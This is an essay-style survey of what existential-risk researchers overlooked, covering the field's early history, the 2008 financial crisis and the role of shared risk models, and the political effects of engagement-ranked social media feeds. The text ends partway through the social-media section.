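# What existential-risk researchers failed to foresee or underweighted

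## The field, its early map of dangers, and what counts as a miss

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the early 2000s, a small number of researchers, institutes and funders have studied these risks along with global catastrophic risks, a wider group that threatens serious harm on a global scale. Their subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability. The same period included the 2008 financial crisis, political upheavals in which social media played a part, the weakening of democracy in several countries, a renewed danger of war between great powers, and the release of advanced AI as a chatbot anyone could use. The field's early work gave little space to most of these developments, and its members had expected AI to take a quite different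 form. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what they had set out to do and what they wrote beforehand.

### How the field began

People worried about the end of humanity long before its study became a discipline. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces secular thinking about extinction to writers such as Lord Byron and Mary Shelley, and then to scientists alarmed by their own subjects. Physicists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and others warned that soot from burning cities could block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". Such work mostly dealt with one danger at a time. Beard and Torres, who both belong to the field, date its start as a single discipline to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that put all such dangers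 into one category.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He defined existential risks as those both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His global but endurable risks included global recessions, "even major ones", a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He wrote that for the species as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He called the war and the empire extremely horrible and added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable, but they fell outside his subject because humanity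 could recover from them.

He then divided existential risks by how they would end. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach a more advanced condition. In a "shriek", some advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible. In a "whimper", one arises but slowly loses everything worth having. He ranked the bangs by rough probability, with deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology (a hypothetical technology for building machines atom by atom) first, nuclear holocaust second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Each of the four groups had an entry for "something unforeseen", because he thought it foolish to assume that anyone had already imagined every serious danger. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

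### Institutes, money and phases

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg, a long-time researcher there, wrote its history after it closed, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. According to Sandberg, the institute began with a three-year term and money from James Martin, who also funded a larger Oxford school for research on the century's problems. For the first few years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and staff sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The small staff may help explain why the field left some subjects out in 2008.

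Until 2016 about 60% of the institute's funds came from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 just before the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy.

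The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge in 2012, with the Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. Beard and Torres credit effective altruism with helping to found it, the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). Effective altruists rank causes by how much good extra effort would do, based on how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. A problem is neglected if it receives little money and work, so this test steers effort away from dangers that many professionals already work on. Beard and Torres say that many in the movement put AI first for this reason, without necessarily thinking it the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

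Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves:

- **The techno-utopian wave** began with Bostrom's paper. It joined a hope that technology would lift people beyond their biological limits to the view that more happy lives make a better world. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies to which our own belongs, holds 10^13 stars, each able to support about 10^10 people, which gives 10^23 lives per century. Losing such a future outweighs almost anything else, so he proposed a rule of thumb: maximise the probability that no existential disaster occurs. In practice researchers took each danger separately, traced the chain from cause to catastrophe, and looked for a link to break.
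- **The effective-altruist wave** grew after 2009. It brought most of the money, along with a habit of putting explicit probabilities on uncertain events and multiplying them by what was at stake.
- **The systems wave** is the most recent, with early signs in 2014. Its members study how vulnerable societies are as well as what might hit them. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge, for instance, classified catastrophes in 2018 by the critical systems that fail, the ways the failure spreads around the world, and the reasons why people do not stop it.

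Beard and Torres count themselves in the systems wave, so they criticize the earlier waves as members of a rival school. Even so, when the financial system broke down in 2008, the field had hardly begun to study how trouble in one part of a society spreads to others.

### How bad is bad enough?

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, goes beyond existential risk to cover any risk that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Bostrom and Ćirković admitted that the term has no sharp definition. They excluded a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, and included one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, even if some region escapes. They deliberately left the range in between vague. By this standard global catastrophes have happened many times, and their examples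 include the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and Stalinist totalitarianism.

Money alone can therefore make an event a global catastrophe, so the 2008 crisis, whose losses ran into the trillions, may qualify. Financial losses count for less under a stricter definition that Beard and Torres quote, which requires the death of roughly 10% of humanity or comparable damage. With eight billion people alive, 10% is 800 million, eighty times the 2008 definition's bound of 10 million deaths. A critic and a defender of the field who use different definitions can agree on every fact about a crisis and still disagree over whether it belonged to the field's subject.

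### The map of July 2008

The book and a conference appeared together, and between them they give the best single picture of what the field then thought worth worrying about. After an introduction and eight background chapters, on matters such as cognitive bias, insurance and public policy, come thirteen chapters on particular dangers:

- **Risks from nature:** supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space.
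- **Risks from unintended consequences:** climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and social collapse.
- **Risks from hostile acts:** nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.

The introduction lists "economic collapse" among the candidate catastrophes on its first page, but the book has no chapter on it. The book also has no chapter on large-scale conventional war, an omission the editors regretted in a footnote. The closest it comes to covering economic breakdown is a chapter on social collapse by the economist Robin Hanson, who described how people might stop trusting courts, bank accounts and even paper money. He was mainly interested in how such a breakdown multiplies the damage from some other disaster. The introduction also cites a 2007 World Economic Forum report, based on the opinions of business leaders, economists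 and academics, that put the chance of a collapse in asset prices at 10 to 20% over ten years, with losses above a trillion dollars. Bostrom and Cirkovic used this as an example of how businesses perceive risk, then complained that several risks in the Forum's survey were poorly defined.

The conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School. It aimed to give delegates an overview of the key risks and of current thinking about each, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* event page. Four of the twenty-one lectures concerned space, with two on asteroid and comet impacts, one on exploding stars and one on the death of the universe. Judging by the titles and the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), no speaker took banking, elections, the news media or conventional war as a main subject. Peter Taylor's lecture on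 insurance came closest to finance. He proposed to show how computer models had "tamed" the estimation of many extreme risks, and why they would fall short for new ones such as threats from biotechnology. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy eight weeks after the conference closed. Joseph Cirincione was hopeful about nuclear weapons, and judged the prospects for a solution better than they had been for almost fifteen years.

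Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, recorded what the participants themselves expected. They asked for a best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are the median answers:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
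| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The ranking of the dangers changes from column to column. War and natural pandemics lead by a wide margin at a million deaths, while AI comes second from last. At extinction, AI and nanotechnology weapons lead, war is close behind at 4%, and the median for natural pandemics is close to zero. The medians for AI are the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, as if an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would very probably kill everyone. A person who cares chiefly about extinction will find little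 reason in this table to spend time on natural pandemics, although only war is more likely to kill a million people.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the numbers from their informal survey "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant a probability of zero, and this would push the medians up. They expected cognitive biases to distort the guesses, including the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. They didn't report the number of respondents. The rows also overlap, since a nuclear war is also a war, so adding them up would count some risks twice.

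The survey was also limited because its questions covered only deaths, with no equivalent of the book's dollar threshold. A slump, a rigged election or a public that no longer believes the news would have counted only if it killed a million people. Sandberg and Bostrom did invite respondents to add other dangers, and several named a totalitarian world government, climate disasters and resource shortages. Others suggested bad crisis management and attacks on societies that depend on brittle computer systems. None of the suggestions they reported concerned economic collapse or the internet's effect on politics.

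The map also had successes. Participants thought a natural pandemic that killed at least a million people was more likely than not, and Covid-19 killed millions. Sandberg recalls that the institute's biosafety team warned colleagues in early 2020 to prepare to work from home.

### Forecasts and priorities

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, while a priority is a claim about what deserves more work. The two often differ, and much unfair criticism of the field, and some unfair defence of it, comes from confusing them. Someone can be certain that there will be another recession and still choose to study asteroids, because thousands of economists already study recessions and only a handful of people track asteroids.

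The institute openly reasoned this way. According to Sandberg, its staff accepted that it was often wiser to leave a good subject to other people or to a later date, and they tried to work where one more researcher would add most. Bostrom and Cirkovic told readers not to judge how serious a risk was by the number of pages it received. They had included some small risks because it is useful to learn that a risk is small, and they attributed part of the selection to circumstances beyond their control. The lack of a chapter on banking is therefore fairly weak evidence about priorities, and it is not a prediction that the banks would hold.

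This defence has limits. Bostrom and Cirkovic argued for studying dangers side by side because people who study them one at a time fixate on the one or two that have caught the public or expert imagination, and neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce. They also observed that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from the effects on social order. Researchers who believe both things have a reason to ask what is weakening social order, even when the cause looks ordinary. Leaving a problem to others is also a good policy only if they are handling it adequately. Outsiders can use both points to check the field's priorities against its own reasoning, without expecting it to have predicted particular events.

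### Three kinds of miss

Misses come in different kinds, and the difference matters because each calls for a different remedy.

- **Omission:** the danger was absent from the field's lists, or nobody in the field studied it. The political effects of social media are an example, with no chapter, no lecture and no line in the survey.
- **Underweighting:** the danger was on the lists but got less attention than the field's own reasoning called for. Conventional war between major powers is a candidate, given a 98% median for wars that kill a million people and an editors' footnote in place of a chapter.
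- **Wrong form:** researchers expected the danger, but it arrived in a shape they had not pictured. Bostrom in 2002 imagined a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating machine to solve a mathematical problem, and what the public met twenty years later was a chatbot.

Some cases can fit more than one label. Economic collapse appears in a list on the book's first page but is not studied anywhere in the book, so it is an omission under this definition, though a lenient reader might call it underweighted.

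Hindsight distorts any list of missed dangers. The financial crisis, social media, democratic decline, renewed great-power rivalry and the chatbot were all chosen after their outcomes were known. Nobody lists the dangers that the field ignored and that never came to anything, so these five cases cannot yield an error rate. They can show how a particular danger came to be overlooked, provided the comparison is with what people had written, or could have known, at the time. The absence of a predicted catastrophe so far doesn't refute the early map of dangers either. The survey's respondents were guessing about the period up to 2100, and eighteen years without a nanotechnology weapon are weak evidence about the remaining seventy-four.

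It would also be unfair to judge the field on subjects it never took up. It did not set out to forecast recessions or elections, and Bostrom said in 2002 that even a major global recession lay outside his topic. A miss can fairly count against the field if it bears on the field's own purpose. Some mid-severity disruptions, meaning events that harm many countries for years without coming near extinction, may themselves cross the 2008 threshold for a global catastrophe. Others may matter as risk factors, conditions that raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. A slump that leaves governments poorer and less willing to cooperate could make a nuclear crisis or a pandemic harder to manage, and it would then concern the field even if the slump itself killed nobody. The critic has to show, case by case, that such a link is real.

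## The 2008 financial crisis

Lehman Brothers, one of the largest investment banks in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. A credit squeeze that had begun the year before then turned into a worldwide slump. Existential-risk researchers had already published several of the ideas needed to understand what was happening, but in separate chapters on other subjects, and nobody had applied them to the banks.

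### What the field had written

The chart of risks in Bostrom and Cirkovic's introduction contains one economic downturn, a "recession in a country", which they classed as a local, endurable harm, not a global catastrophe. The chart has no entry for a recession in many countries at once. They came closer in their summary of Hanson's chapter on social collapse, where they warned that a fairly small disturbance in a vulnerable part of the world economy might unravel the institutions and expectations on which the whole economy depends. This describes 2008 well, but it is only one sentence, and the shocks Hanson had in mind were mostly wars, plagues, earthquakes and storms.

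The systems engineer Yacov Haimes wrote the chapter with the most useful tools. He described a modern country as a large system of interdependent systems, including economic ones, that can respond out of proportion to a shock. Separate agencies and firms run these systems, often with competing aims. His examples, however, were hospitals, water pipes and bridges. Cracks in a bridge's deck can speed up corrosion, which leaves the bridge weaker in a flood, yet engineers usually analysed each kind of failure separately.

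Haimes also showed how an average can hide the worst outcomes. Suppose a water supply has a 10% chance of contamination at 2 parts per billion and a 0.001% chance of contamination at 20,000 parts per billion. Each adds 0.2 parts per billion to the expected value, since 0.1 × 2 = 0.00001 × 20,000, but a sensible manager would not treat them alike. He recommended calculating separate averages for mild, moderate and extreme outcomes. A bank that watched only its average loss on mortgages would have made the mistake he described.

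Peter Taylor's chapter on insurance includes a table of catastrophes that lists "financial dislocation" among the systemic causes of large losses, with the stock market crash of 2000 as the example. Taylor observed that market crashes, like avalanches, can come from the inner structure of a system with no clear outside cause. He also warned insurers that losses only loosely linked in normal times may arrive together in extreme ones. After technology shares collapsed in 2000, investors sued banks and company directors, Enron and WorldCom failed, and insurers faced huge claims from all of it.

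Taylor's remedy was the copula, a mathematical function that combines the separate probabilities of several losses into the probability that they happen together. Banks already used copulas to price mortgage securities, but they favoured the Gaussian copula, which treats the most extreme losses as almost independent of one another. Their use of copulas therefore hid the danger Taylor was worried about.

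The nearest thing to a warning was Sandberg's *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post that summed up the Oxford conference's talks on 24 July, four days after it closed. Sandberg asked whether preventing small disasters might store up large ones, as when foresters put out every small fire and dead wood piles up until a great fire comes. He thought saving banks from failure might likewise add to the "inefficiencies and distributed risk" of the whole system. Britain had nationalised the lender Northern Rock in February, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March. Lehman failed less than eight weeks after the post.

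It would be too generous to call this a forecast, since Sandberg used banks to illustrate a general point and gave no date or size for a crash. He then listed the conference's top existential worries as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and sudden extinctions that nobody had yet thought of. He did write later in the piece that a disaster could kill by disrupting a fragile world economy, and that few people were working on how to make civilisation more resilient. The analogy also has the awkward implication that refusing to rescue a bank is safe only while little dead wood has built up. Much had built up by September, when the US government let Lehman fail and the crisis spread.

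### How the crisis spread

The crisis began with bad loans. In *How Bad Was It?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) blame reckless lending, careless rating agencies, lax regulation, government incentives that encouraged risk, and interest rates that stayed too low for too long. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold them to investors around the world. They expected bundling to make the loans safer, since a few defaults in a pool of thousands do little harm. That holds only if borrowers default for separate reasons, and a nationwide fall in house prices gives many of them reason to default at once.

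Investors could not inspect every loan, so they relied on ratings, which came from models. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015), a white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of Oxford researchers and insurance professionals, attributes much of the damage to these models. Nearly everyone in the mortgage-securities business used more or less the same ones, because the rating agencies had made them standard. Prices were sensitive to the models' assumptions, which were wrong. By making the securities look safe, the models also fed the bubble, which made the underlying loans riskier. JB Crozet, a modeller at the insurer Amlin, told the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2015) that when defaults by borrowers with poor credit went far outside the models' range, "the whole market went at the same time".

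Banks that share a model are more likely to all be wrong at once. Suppose ten banks each use a model with a one-in-ten chance of a serious error. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but one in ten if the banks all use the same model. A regulator who inspects the banks one at a time will see no difference between the two cases.

Mortgage losses alone would have hurt mainly the owners of the securities and the banks, but short-term funding turned the losses into a panic. Large investment banks had little money of their own and paid for long-lived assets by borrowing for days or weeks at a time. A firm that holds $100 of assets, funded with $3 of its own money and $97 of debt, is insolvent once the assets lose more than 3% of their value. Lenders knew that some firms held bad securities but could not tell which, so each had good reason to stop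 lending to all of them. A firm that lost its loans had to sell assets quickly, which lowered prices and caused losses at every other firm with similar assets, including well-run ones.

Lehman's bankruptcy turned the squeeze into an open run. A money market fund that investors had treated as safe as cash had lent to Lehman and could not repay them in full, so people rushed to pull their money out of similar funds. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed mortgage securities for many other firms. Atkinson and colleagues recount that lenders tightened credit, home building plunged, share and commodity prices crashed and job losses mounted. The slump spread abroad through falling trade and foreign banks' holdings of American securities. World output fell in 2009 for the first time in decades.

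A list of hazards, each with its own probability and damage, can include a housing slump, a recession and, as in Taylor's table, a financial crash. But it has no place for the steps between the slump and the recession, because shared models, short-term funding and a run are relations between firms. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey was a list of this kind, with one row per danger. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the way the parts of a system interact, "rather than faults in the parts themselves". This definition doesn't quite fit 2008, since many of the loans were bad, but the losses on those loans were small beside the damage that followed, and the links between firms account for most of the difference.

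### Did it count as a global catastrophe?

Bostrom and Cirkovic's own threshold of $10 trillion offers a test, and the best-known estimate of the crisis's cost comes from the Dallas study.

Atkinson and colleagues estimated what the US economy would have produced without the crisis and subtracted what it had produced, or was likely to produce, up to 2023, when they assumed that output would be back on trend. They tried three versions of the trend:

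- Output per head keeps growing at 2.1% a year, the average from 1984 to 2007.
- Output per working-age adult grows at 2% a year, which allows for an ageing population.
- Output follows the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the economy could produce, with the effects of the recession removed.

They also allowed for the possibility that high oil prices would have caused a mild recession in 2008 anyway. They put the resulting loss at $6 trillion to $14 trillion in 2012 dollars, or $50,000 to $120,000 for every US household, and called this estimate conservative. If growth stayed at the 2 to 3% a year that forecasters then expected, the loss would be 65 to 165% of one year's output. They added that the rest of the world probably lost a similar amount or more.

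Prices rose by about 6% between 2008 and 2012, so the $10 trillion bound comes to roughly $10.6 trillion in the same dollars.

| Loss counted | Low estimate | High estimate | Above the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output, main estimate | $6 trillion | $14 trillion | Only at the high end |
| US output, if growth stays at 2 to 3% | $10 trillion | $25 trillion | Just short at the low end |
| US output plus an equal loss abroad | $12 trillion | $28 trillion | Yes |
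| US wealth, judged from household spending | $15 trillion | $30 trillion | Yes |

The last row is another estimate of the American loss, so it should not be added to the others. It is based on how much poorer households must have felt to cut their spending as much as they did. Atkinson and colleagues warn that tighter credit may explain part of that cut.

By the field's own standard, then, the crisis probably was a global catastrophe. The weakest part of this case is the doubling to account for losses abroad, which rests on a rough comparison. Some of the lost output may also have had other causes. Spread over sixteen years, $12 trillion to $28 trillion is roughly 1 to 2% of world output a year, which many people would hesitate to call a catastrophe. The crisis also fell far short of the alternative threshold of 10 million deaths.

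The monetary threshold may have been too low, as a defender could argue, but Bostrom and Cirkovic chose it. Their own example of a $10 trillion loss was an influenza pandemic, and they gave that subject a chapter. They expressed regret about leaving out conventional war, but not about leaving out finance.

### What the field did afterwards

The field's one sustained project on the lessons of 2008 began almost five years later, prompted by an insurer. Amlin, later renamed MS Amlin, was already a major funder of the Future of Humanity Institute. The company says the crisis showed the danger of relying too heavily on models, which led it to commission the research. The collaboration started in May 2013, according to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013), which argued that methods for modelling large risks can themselves create risk when they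 contain hidden assumptions. At the first conference, the ecologist Robert May spoke about the structure of the connections between financial institutions (Oxford Martin School, 2014). About 30 researchers and practitioners contributed to the project's white paper, which the Oxford Martin School announced in November 2015 in *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models*.

The working party found sources of trouble in the models, in the organisations that use them and in human habit. Good catastrophe models are expensive to build, so a few specialist firms build them and many insurers license them. Insurers then have less reason to employ people who could criticise the models, and one flaw can affect the whole market. The working party feared that regulation could make this worse. Under Solvency II, European rules then about to take effect, insurers needed a regulator's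 approval for any in-house model they used to set their capital reserves, and regulators might look harder for errors in unfamiliar models than in familiar ones. As for habit, a chief underwriter who once received a quarterly report with an expert's caveats can now call up the same figures every day without the caveats, and may start to base long-term decisions on them.

The white paper gives an example of how far a model can be from experience. Engineers have put the chance of a reactor meltdown at about one in a million a year. Civil reactors have had three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or two in 10,000, which is 200 times higher. The comparison is a little unfair, because the low figure comes from a report on advanced designs and the accidents happened at older plants. Using several models helps, but less than one might hope, because they can share errors. Programmers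 who write the same software independently, for example, tend to make similar mistakes in the same places.

The guidance recommends keeping a variety of models in use, learning from near misses, and testing how the whole industry would be affected by a flaw in a major model. The working party also designed a scorecard that shows whether a firm's practices are likely to raise or lower the shared risk, but does not claim that it measures that risk exactly.

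These findings are useful, but they concern insurers, and banks appear mainly as a warning. The working party considered insurance inherently safer than most of finance. AIG's rescue makes that view seem complacent, although much of AIG's trouble came from guaranteeing securities rather than from ordinary insurance.

Open Philanthropy, the funder closest to the field, did spend money on recessions. Its *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* programme made 39 grants worth more than $26 million. From 2014 to 2021 the programme funded research and advocacy in the United States, mainly to persuade policymakers to give more weight to unemployment, and it then turned to Europe. *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2017)* describes a typical grant, $1.1 million for a campaign in favour of looser monetary policy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 to the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive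 think tank, partly to prepare for the next US recession. Such grants could make a recession shorter or milder, but they did little about the causes of a crash, such as shared models and short-term funding.

Work on financial fragility seems to have stayed sparse. As of 2026, the Amlin collaboration still appears to be the field's longest effort on any financial subject. Researchers in the systems wave have developed terms that would suit banks, but have mostly applied them to catastrophes in general. In *Global catastrophic financial risks?*, an undated thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member asked for analyses of dangers such as AI traders cornering the capital markets or a sudden tax change crashing the housing market. One person replied with institutes elsewhere that study systemic risk, and said they knew of no effective altruists working on the question. That is one person's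 impression and only weak evidence that no effective altruists were working on it.

### The defence and the political aftermath

The field has a reasonable defence. A recession has no plausible path to extinction, since output falls by a few percent and then recovers. Thousands of economists, central bankers and regulators were also already working on financial stability, so one more researcher could do more good elsewhere.

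The argument about numbers helps a young researcher decide where to work, but it is less useful for judging whether experts were handling the danger well, because most economists did not foresee the crisis. Philosophers at Oxford would probably have done no better. But Bostrom and Cirkovic took most of their chapters from outside specialists, so adding one on banking would have taken the institute little effort. They had already published Haimes on linked failures and Taylor on losses that occur together, and they could have asked an economist whether either idea applied to banks.

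The claim about extinction is true of the direct effects, but a financial crisis could still matter as a risk factor if it makes governments weaker or more extreme. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. Far-right parties raised their combined share of the vote by about 30% within five years of the start of a recession that came with a banking crisis. That is a proportional rise, so a far right with 6% of the vote would reach about 8%. Far-left parties did not gain as much.

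Governing also became harder as majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties, especially after the Second World War. Funke and colleagues measured the splitting by the chance that two members of parliament picked at random belong to different parties. In a shorter account, *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), they report that street protest more than doubled in the five years after a crisis and anti-government demonstrations almost tripled.

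Funke and colleagues found that these political effects were much stronger after financial crises than after ordinary recessions, which had little or no effect, or after severe slumps without a financial crash. This suggests that the depth of the slump alone does not explain them. The possible explanations they offer are that voters see a banking crisis as an inexcusable failure of policy, that disputes between creditors and debtors become bitter, and that people resent bailouts. If the last explanation is right, Sandberg's worry about rescuing banks was too narrow, since a rescue can do political damage even when it works.

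Banking crises do not strike countries at random, and some of the resentment may come from the credit boom beforehand rather than the crisis itself. Funke and colleagues also counted as far right a number of newer populist parties that accept democracy, so the 30% gain was not all for fascism. Most of the effects faded, and after ten years only the number of parties in parliament was still clearly higher than usual.

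Debt from a financial crisis may weaken governments after the crisis itself has ended. The Dallas Fed's *Bottom-line cost of 2007–09 financial crisis* (2013) notes that US government debt would have been trillions of dollars lower without the crisis, and that the extra debt reduces the government's capacity to respond to another crisis.

Financial crises tend to make politics more extreme and governments weaker for several years, which is enough to make them a candidate risk factor, but the evidence does not show how often such periods lead to something worse. In the 1930s, economic collapse helped bring the Nazis to power, and Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Second World War and the Nazi genocides among past global catastrophes. Most crises since then have led to nothing comparable. A permanent loss would require something irreversible to happen during the bad years, and Funke and colleagues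 did not study how likely that is. Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book could have addressed the question, but it mainly discussed what might allow a totalitarian regime to last, such as better surveillance or a world government with no rivals.

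## The political effects of social media

Social media could have a more lasting effect on politics than a banking crisis, because billions of people now get some of their news through it. Most of the political damage from a banking crisis fades within ten years. Existential-risk researchers left social media out of their 2008 survey of dangers and began to write about it only about ten years later. The delay matters most if social media does serious harm, and researchers still disagree about whether it does.

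### Who noticed, and when

The gap was easy to excuse in July 2008, when Facebook had fewer than 100 million users, who mostly used it to keep up with friends. Eli Pariser, an American activist, warned in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that personalised feeds would hide opposing views, but alarm became widespread only later. *Protecting Democracy from Disinformation* traces it to the 2016 US presidential election, after which policymakers and experts began to fear that online disinformation might threaten democracy.

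In 2017 the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow published a study of how much fake news Americans had seen before the 2016 election. In March 2018 Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among about 126,000 stories spread on Twitter, false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. That month, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the head of a UN inquiry said that social media had played a determining role in Myanmar, where the army had driven some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country.

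In February 2018, researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers automated propaganda and fake video. The report is mainly about what attackers might do with AI, and much less about how ordinary social media feeds choose what to show.

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, May 2019) proposed that effective altruists work on recommender systems, software such as Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page that picks a few items for each user from a very large number. Companies tune this software to raise clicks and time spent, which Vendrov and Nixon thought were only weakly related to what users care about.

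Politics played a small part in their case. They listed radicalisation among several side effects, but based their figures for direct harm on the quality of people's time. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the world would gain the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. They argued mainly that work on recommender systems would be good practice for controlling much more capable AI. On a scale devised by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, they gave the direct problem 20 to 23 points and its contribution to reducing AI risk 23 to 26. Climate change scored 20 and AI 27. Vendrov had very low confidence that the numbers were meaningful.

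Other forum posts followed in 2020, including *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*. The field's first long study of the political side, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), came out on 14 October. It introduced the term epistemic security, meaning a society's ability to protect the ways it produces, shares and checks reliable information. In a 2023 conference paper, lead author Elizabeth Seger asked whether epistemic security should be a priority for people who study global catastrophes. The field therefore first proposed work on feeds two to three years after the general alarm, and published a full study four years after it.

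### How a feed is ranked

Early recommender systems asked people what they liked. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, collected ratings that users gave with a single keystroke, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. The big platforms now rely mostly on behaviour. Their software works in three steps:

1. It gathers posts that the user might see, along with records of what the user has clicked, shared or watched before.
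2. A model estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, including a retweet, a reply and a pause of at least two minutes.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

Suppose a platform ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, whether the reply is friendly or furious. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. A post that insults the other political party has a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 0.64 and ranks higher, even if nobody at the company wants an angry feed.

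Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking software amplifies divisive content. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the software would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

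The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the unranked ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and among political tweets the gap was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case, and left readers with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents (0.17). Overall, users liked the ranked list very slightly better, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the unranked list. The unranked list contained only tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow, so those choices cannot explain the extra anger.

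This is good evidence that ranking by engagement favours hostile posts, at least on Twitter in early 2023. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Each gave an opinion straight after reading a tweet, so the audit cannot show whether the opinions lasted.

### From an angry feed to a failed response

In *Exploring epistemic security* (December 2022), Seger described how social media feeds might weaken a society in a crisis. People short of time judge a claim by whether many others believe it and whether people close to them do. Automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, and recommender systems can steer propaganda towards those most likely to accept it. The posts that hold attention best often appeal to emotion and group loyalty, whether or not they are true. Readers then grow more suspicious of outsiders and experts.

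People who receive conflicting information will probably reach conflicting conclusions. If they no longer trust the same authorities, a government cannot easily persuade them to act together, even when it knows what to do. Seger, who co-wrote the 2020 report, gave vaccination as an example in *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), an essay reprinted by the Kenyan newspaper The Star, since refusals by a large enough group would put everyone at risk. She added that people may panic over a danger that does not exist. In 2017 a scuffle on a London Underground platform set off a stampede at Oxford Circus, fed by false reports on Twitter of gunfire.

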